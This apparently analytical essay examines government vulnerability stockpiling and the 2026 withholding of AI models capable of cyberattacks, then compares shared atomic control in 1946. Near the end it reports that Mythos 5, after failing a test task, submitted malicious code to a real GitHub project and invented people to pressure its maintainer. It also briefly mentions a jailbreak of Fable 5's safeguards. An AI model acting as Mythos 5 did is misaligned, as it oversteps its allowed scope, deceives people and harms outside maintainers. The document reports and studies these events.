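A state does not always have to choose between defence and attack, as an important case from the 1970s showed. By 1974 cryptographers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ slightly, studies how the differences carry through to the encrypted text, and uses the patterns to work out the secret key.

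IBM was then designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. IBM's designers strengthened it against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept their reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, discovered the attack independently and presented it in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, while several other ciphers, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, were very weak against it.

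In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, confirmed that IBM had known about the technique. He explained that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed it, and that this would have reduced the American lead in cryptography because the technique worked against many ciphers. It stayed out of published research for about 16 years, almost four times as long as the American atomic monopoly lasted, though cryptographers in another country may also have found it and kept it secret.

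The United States could protect its own cipher, DES, and keep the attack secret because IBM built the defence in from the start and didn't have to explain it. A software company usually can't do this, because its patch reveals the flaw. But the secrecy left users of other ciphers exposed, and because nobody would explain the design of DES, many cryptographers suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

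### When to use a stored flaw

A state that keeps a flaw also has to decide when to use it, because using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled this decision using three variables. Stealth (S) is the chance that an attack method will still work next year if its holder uses it now. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now. The stakes are how much the holder would gain from using it today. The holder knows today's stakes but knows only roughly how often higher stakes will arise.

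The best policy is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold. If f is the chance that they reach it in any year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 next year, the method is worth

V = fG ÷ (1 − wP + fw(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die and w at 0.9. When stealth is half of persistence, the holder should use the method even on a roll of 1 if it has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year unused, but should wait for at least a 4 if it is certain to last. Greater stealth favours earlier use. With persistence at 0.8, the holder should wait for at least a 3 if stealth is 0.1, but should use the method on any roll if stealth is also 0.8, because using it then does not reduce its chance of surviving.

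Real stakes vary more than the rolls of a die, since a war matters far more than an ordinary week of spying. This makes waiting to use a flaw more attractive. A country that judges its exposure by the attacks it sees in quiet times may therefore underestimate what its rivals have ready.

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, fits the model. Its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-days, and fixing any one of them could have spoiled it. Its stealth was high, as its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, so the attackers had good reason to use it quickly. This is weak support for the model because Axelrod and Iliev judged the three quantities after they knew what had happened.

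A government that uses a flaw can also reveal it to its enemies. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it.

### How often others find the same flaw

If rivals and criminals hardly ever find the flaws an agency keeps secret, keeping them endangers few people. In 2017, two American research teams tried to measure how often others find the same flaws and got quite different answers.

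*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examines 207 zero-days that a private group of researchers found or bought between 2002 and 2016. The study uses the group, which it calls by the pseudonym Busby, as a stand-in for a government. A flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws Busby held in a typical year, 0.87 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

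The yearly figure of 5.7 per cent may understate the risk of a flaw becoming public. A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, or about 17 per cent a year. The 5.7 per cent is a median, so unusually bad years hardly affect it, which may explain part of the gap. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, a company that sells attack methods, also said that in his experience the average life of a flaw was closer to one year.

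Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties separately reported the same serious flaw to the makers of four programs:

| Software | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
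| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues corrected these figures after their first version, from July 2017, mistakenly counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing software had generated by itself. The original abstract also suggested that flaws the American government was keeping might account for up to a third of all zero-days that defenders detected in use each year. They removed this thought experiment about intelligence agencies' flaws in the October revision.

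The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Busby's researchers were skilled and wanted flaws they could exploit, while some of the flaws in the other study might be useless to an attacker. Harder flaws seem to be rediscovered less often. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws. The rediscovery rate was 16.9 per cent in its most severe category and 28.1 per cent in the next most severe.

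The two studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw only when it passed from a private group to the public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any two independent finders, including the software maker's own staff. Over 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues could count only rediscoveries made before the patch, and nobody who meant to exploit a flaw would have reported it, so their rate is probably too low for the flaws they studied. But some of the finders may have been following one another's work, which would have raised the rate.

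A government's stockpile probably resembles Busby's more than a browser's list of bug reports, which favours the lower estimate. But neither team could measure the most important figure, how often a hostile agency secretly finds the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study. The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a little evidence, since somebody had already found and fixed one of its five serious flaws. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on that 20 per cent figure, because nobody knows how typical those five were. Neither study counted theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked.

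### What AI may do to rediscovery

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rediscovery rate since AI models became good at finding flaws. The CVE Program, which runs the standard catalogue of known flaws, held a forum on AI on 30 July 2026. *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) records concern that AI tools are raising the number of reported flaws. More reports don't necessarily mean that more people are finding the same flaws, because there may be a very large number left to find.

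Still, Landolt and colleagues have good reason to expect more overlap. A popular AI model is a widely available testing tool, and Herr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such tools make different parties more likely to find the same flaw.

As a rough calculation, if the yearly risk is 5.7 per cent and the number of equally capable people or machines searching independently rises tenfold, the yearly risk rises to 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44 per cent.

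The two models predict different responses. In a version of the stockpiling game where the rediscovery rate, r, is a separate number, evenly matched states both stockpile as long as public harm, δ, is below (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r). Before either state would disclose, public harm has to reach 0.89 at a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, 0.77 at 12.7 per cent and 0.39 at 44 per cent. More rediscovery should therefore lead to more disclosure, though the difference between the two 2017 estimates hardly changes the result.

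In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the holder of a flaw should attack sooner when others are more likely to rediscover it. The model represents the stakes as the roll of a die. If a flaw has a 10 per cent chance of remaining usable after an attack, its holder should wait for a roll of at least 4 when the yearly risk of rediscovery is 5.7 per cent, but only for a 2 when the risk is 44 per cent. Together, the models suggest that more rediscovery would lead governments to keep fewer flaws but use the ones they keep sooner and over smaller matters.

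### How the United States decides

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it finds. In government jargon, an "equity" is an agency's interest in a decision. Six months after WannaCry, the government published a 14-page charter describing the process, as Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017) reported.

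Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, serves as the board's secretariat. When an agency submits a flaw, the others have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board is supposed to reconsider the flaws it has kept.

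It weighs four groups of considerations, which Ablon lists as defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and relations with international partners. In practice, members ask how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They also ask how valuable the flaw is for spying and whether the agency could get the same intelligence another way. The charter assigns no weights to these questions.

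Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers may prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone but didn't buy the technical details, so it had no flaw to submit for review. An agency that wants to avoid the board could presumably buy access to a tool instead of searching for flaws itself. The process also exempts products that are insecure by design and mistakes people make in setting products up.

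The US government has published very few figures. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed over 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States (cited in Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*). It didn't say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. In the first public figures under a law requiring annual reports, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of these had gone through the government's review process in an earlier year, which shows that the review board sometimes changes its mind. The government didn't say how many flaws it had kept.

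Even a high disclosure rate could be misleading. An agency that discloses 91 minor flaws and keeps nine as serious as EternalBlue has disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws it found, but has left most of the danger in place.

The government doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2017 charter. Rapid7, a security company, has called for the process to be updated in a set of proposals on AI and software flaws. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to form a second body, a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, to receive reports of flaws and get the flaws patched. The Treasury runs it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

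The clearinghouse's members include the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The agency has useful expertise, and CPO Magazine notes that it has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to search government code for weaknesses. But the NSA also attacks foreign computers, and the clearinghouse collects flaws before anyone has fixed them. Companies that report flaws need to know whether the NSA may use them before they are patched.

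### China's 48-hour rule

China has gone further. Under rules in force since 1 September 2021, a company that makes or supplies network products in China must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the state, and forbid them to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

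In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that companies worldwide used, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

The American process covers flaws that the government finds, buys or otherwise learns about. Under the Chinese rule, the state also learns of flaws that companies would have found and fixed anyway. Those flaws may stay useful for only weeks, because the maker is already working on a patch. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, it would make sense to use such a flaw at once, even for a small gain.

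In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and said the new rule was probably part of the reason. The timing fits, but Microsoft couldn't observe what happened inside the ministry, and the hackers may have become better at finding flaws. The rule can also help with defense, since a government that hears about flaws early can warn its hospitals and power companies.

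### The case for keeping flaws, and the reply

American officials argue for keeping only some flaws secret. In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that a huge secret stockpile would not be in the national interest, but that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. After WannaCry, Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament. The stockpiling game partly supports his argument, because a state that discloses while its rival stockpiles is worse off than if both had disclosed.

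Those who favor keeping flaws secret also point to how rarely others rediscover them. As Ablon explains, the low rate could mean that software contains so many flaws that fixing one gives little protection, or that flaws are so hard to find that an enemy is unlikely to have the same one. Either would weaken the case for disclosure. NSA officials have long used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws they think only the United States can exploit.

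Critics answer that outsiders can be likely to find at least one flaw in a stockpile even if they are unlikely to find any particular one. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the American government held dozens of zero-days. If it held 50, and each had an independent 5.7 per cent chance of rediscovery in a year, outsiders would find about three a year on average and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his team found, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly.

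Theft is probably the stronger objection. "Nobody but us" is a judgement about who could find a flaw, but the people who stole EternalBlue didn't have to find the flaw it used. After a theft, the agency has to notice the loss and warn the software's maker in time, as the NSA did with Microsoft.

None of this means governments should disclose every flaw immediately, because the harm a secret flaw could do to the public depends heavily on who uses the software. A flaw in a radio that only a foreign army buys is a good candidate for keeping secret. The Windows flaw behind EternalBlue was a poor candidate, because almost every office in the United States ran Windows and the danger grew with each year that the NSA kept using the flaw.

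## Who gained when AI developers withheld models that can attack computers?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text-writing model GPT-2 but kept back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It then published larger and larger versions, ending with the full one in November. By then other researchers had built similar models, and OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

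The models that developers withheld in 2026 could find and write exploits for zero-days, the kind of flaw that intelligence agencies stockpile. The large technology companies that got early access probably gained the most, because they could repair their own products. Volunteers who maintain free software gained less. The American government gained a tool that few other governments had.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

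On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that it had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and would give it to selected defenders instead. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven other organisations joined the programme of the same name at its launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

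Anthropic withheld its model mainly because other developers would soon have models with the same skills, and some of those developers might not be careful. It wanted defenders to repair the most important software first. It also lacked safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model, so it couldn't release a version that refused dangerous requests. Anthropic had a national motive too, arguing that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

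One of the flaws had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was 16 years old, in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

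The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any such task before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

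Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. But a newer version finished the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI results from May quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

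Progress was much slower for open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. It explained that most of the reports were less than 90 days old, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

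Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported in open-source projects, whatever their severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
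| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, while maintainers released about 23 patches a week. An average of roughly 3,000 flaws were unpatched, so each had about a 0.8 per cent chance of being patched in any given week. At that rate, the average wait would be two and a half years.

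The true wait is probably shorter. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some of them are false alarms that need no patch. The count also misses some unannounced fixes. But a patch protects people only after they install it, and the count stops when the patch is released.

Companies can patch flaws much faster in code they own, because they don't have to persuade an unpaid outsider to do the work. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a product that used one of Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws.

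The backlog itself is also dangerous. By November Anthropic had a list of nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. Many are minor, but the serious ones probably far outnumber the dozens of zero-days that Jason Healey thought the American government held in 2016. Anyone who stole the list could use it immediately, as happened with EternalBlue.

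Others were finding the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 cases in which a maintainer had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. He expects more such cases, because less than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer after almost five months.

Anthropic widened the programme twice. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need tools this powerful, so even the larger group was a tiny fraction of those at risk. On 6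 October it opened three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

### The American government's part

The American government wanted a say in who got the model. Press reports in the spring said the White House opposed giving more organisations access, though the government published no such decision. Any veto had ended by June, when Anthropic expanded access after what it said were several weeks of work with the government and others.

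The most serious claim about the government's own use comes from a *Financial Times* report in early June. According to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper said that the NSA was already using the model for attacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Antipov (2026) covers the same story on a Russian security news site but describes the operations as planned, in *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке* ("They gave Anthropic's most closed model to the intelligence services").

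No public document seems to show which version is right. If the NSA was already attacking, it was exploiting the delay while almost everyone else waited, but if it was only planning to, it had acquired an ability it might never use. Either way, the government's position was odd, because a few months earlier it had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The evidence of defensive use is somewhat better. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that, according to an American official, the model found weaknesses in classified systems when the government tested it on them. This suggests that the government had good reason to want the model even if it never used it to attack anyone.

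The government showed its power most clearly on 12 June. Anthropic had by then built two newer models, Mythos 5, which it restricted, and Fable 5, which it sold to the public with safeguards. That day the government ordered it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access too.

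The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and replied that the technique uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. This is only Anthropic's side, and the government may have known something it didn't share.

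The government lifted the restrictions by 30 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Fable 5 could then go on wider release, while Mythos 5 returned, at least at first, only to a limited group of American organisations that the government had approved. Early in June, by contrast, Anthropic had been extending an older model to defenders in more than 15 countries.

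The order, the shutdown and the partial restoration are on the public record, unlike the reports of offensive operations. They show that a government can control who holds a privately built capability without owning it or having a law that specifically covers it. They don't show that the government used this control to keep the model for its own attacks.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was very short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level on AISI's tests before the end of April, although the newer version of Mythos moved ahead again in May. GPT-5.5 was also widely available, as Anthropic pointed out when it objected to the June order.

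Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived sooner than AISI expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded even that faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether the trend had changed or the two models were a one-off jump.

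The lag between closed and open-weight models is a better measure of the head start over ordinary criminals. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that did equally well and counting the months between their releases.

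GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks it did about as well as a model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to be narrowing. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

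If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with its April level between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because none of the open models it tested had yet had to match April's jump. A result from the same month supports the warning. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The test included writing a working attack for a given flaw. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

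In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That is probably a safer guess than the one based on AISI's lag, but it is still a short time compared with how long repairs take. By 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, 88 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch.

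A large company could fix its own browser within the head start. An open-source project with two volunteers often couldn't fix its software that quickly, and a hospital that installs updates once a year couldn't install the fixes in time.

### Other developers hold back

OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 widely but was more cautious with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

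Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI released the model and withheld one of its skills, so the public got most of the benefits immediately. But the restriction works only as long as the safeguards do, and Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has some weakness.

In October Moonshot left material about hacking out of the training of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. This method suits open models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish a model that would push the limits of what AI could do in hacking.

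On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version with the material left in. The reduction was modest, and the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. A few days earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws. If China adopts the rules, it will join the United States in limiting who may have such tools.

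Moonshot's decision is some evidence against the argument that withholding is pointless because somebody else will publish. That argument would have correctly predicted what happened with GPT-2, but in 2026 three competing developers in two countries each held something back without having promised one another to do so.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some security experts thought the April announcement was largely marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell attracts attention from customers and governments, and Anthropic was charging for access. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the project a public-relations move and disputed the claim that Mythos was better than every other model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it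 without publishing the details.

Anthropic partly answered this by publishing a cryptographic hash for each flaw, a short string of characters computed from the flaw's secret description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can check that the two match, so Anthropic can't quietly change its findings later. But a hash can't show in advance whether a flaw is real or serious, which is what Schneier wanted to know.

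Later evidence suggests that most of the flaws are real but that Anthropic's model overrated them. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 91 per cent were genuine and 62 per cent deserved the rating. Garrity compared flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, and found that the model put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. He also noticed that Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list included only 202. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone could check his figures against the public list.

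Critics also doubted that the model could defeat a competent defender. No one was monitoring AISI's networks, and the model faced no penalty for a noisy attack. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that it was still unclear whether the model was the threat Anthropic claimed.

That was a fair summary in April, but later models have weakened the objection. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes results that AISI published on 1 December. AISI built a tougher network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

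The test was still easier than a real attack on a strong defender. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI responded to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Even so, the result makes the restrictions on Astra look more reasonable than they would have if the model had failed.

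Anthropic seems to have exaggerated how serious many of the individual flaws were, but it was right that AI had become good at finding and exploiting them. Its claim to be far ahead of everyone else held up least well, because GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks.

### Defenders' time or a private weapon

The hackers who did the most visible damage in autumn 2026 didn't need a withheld model. In August, a Chinese security engineer published Artex, a free program that lets almost any AI model break into computer systems with little human help. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that criminals and state hackers used it mostly with cheap Chinese models, and that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. In its alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI mentions attacks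 on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The engineer removed Artex in October, but copies had already spread widely.

Artex weakens one argument for withholding. Commey assumed that opportunists would hardly ever find a substitute for a withheld AI system, so in Commey's model a delay held them back most. According to the FBI, Artex lets people with very little skill run complicated attacks on several targets at once. Opportunists therefore had a substitute in the same year, though it was weaker than Mythos Preview, and giving them Mythos Preview in April would presumably have made things worse.

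Withheld models can also harm people who don't have access to them, even when nobody intends it. In July 2026 Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve protected information from a simulated network during a security test. When it failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack didn't succeed. Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the record, and the model began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. The safeguards Anthropic uses for its public models were off, as they often are for trusted testers.

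The case for the delay is strongest for products like Firefox. Mozilla could fix the flaws itself and had nothing to gain from leaving its browser open to attack, and hundreds of millions of people benefited without using the model.

The case for delay is much weaker for open-source software. Patches released by November fixed 12 per cent of the flaws. Suppose they prevented the same share of the harm, and that adversaries had a 20 per cent chance of getting an equally good model in the meantime. If the harm from immediate release is set at 100, as in the earlier test, delay would prevent only 9.6 units of expected harm. Almost any loss to the public or abuse by a holder would outweigh that. The real benefit was probably higher if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

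Another reading is that the delay gave one state and some large firms a private offensive tool. There is no public evidence that any of the firms deliberately attacked anyone with it. They gained safer products and a better reputation for security, and Anthropic gained influence over who else could get these benefits. The charge is more serious against the American government because it includes the NSA, which hacks foreign networks.

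Both readings can be true, because the NSA can use the same model to protect American systems and to attack foreign ones. The government could have searched its classified systems for flaws without also using the model for offence. If the reports of offensive operations are right, people outside the United States got some of the patches that the delay made possible, but they were also possible targets while they waited for the rest.

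## What could stop a government from exploiting its lead?

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer. Other proposed restraints include openness, legal limits on what a government may do at home, and sharing a dangerous capability among several holders. Rivals can also threaten retaliation or sabotage, though such threats could lead to war. Most of the peaceful restraints need the leading government's cooperation, which is hardest to get when its lead is large.

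### Shared control of the atom

Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, worked out how an international body might control atomic energy. Its technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the plan, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces. They thought a ban on atomic weapons wouldn't work, even with inspectors. Under their plan, an international authority would own or run every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as operating small research reactors.

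Under this plan, no country could lawfully have a dangerous plant of its own, so running one would reveal a violation. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that seizing the nearest ones would bring little advantage. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports the advisers' estimate that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond.

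The advisers hadn't wanted to say how the United States would hand over its monopoly, because they thought writing distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics. Acheson's committee insisted that they explain it. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its troops home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had its large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviets would be stronger.

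The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Together, the advisers' plan and Baruch's speech imply roughly this order. Control of raw materials had to be the authority's first job, and the United States would give up its bombs last, but countries would negotiate the timing of most other steps:

| Stage | What other countries would do | What the United States would do |
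|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Agree on a charter for the authority | Reveal enough theory for others to understand the plan |
| Raw materials | Let the authority survey and control their uranium and thorium | The same, and share what it knew about raw materials |
| Plants and research | Leave all dangerous work to the authority | Transfer its plants and the knowledge needed to run them |
| Full control | Remain under inspection, with punishment for violations | Stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its remaining know-how |

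In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working and punishments were in place, but he gave no dates. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his plan, as the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* describes it, all countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and within six months pass laws to punish violators. They would discuss how to check compliance only after that.

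The Americans had good reasons to want inspection before disarmament. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. Gromyko did little to reassure them when he told the commission, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports, that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

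The Soviet objections were also reasonable. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs and perhaps went on making more. If the Americans then found a reason to abandon the plan, they would still have a monopoly and would know much more about Soviet industry. The advisers had reassured their own government that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point in the transition. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also complained that the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting the plan.

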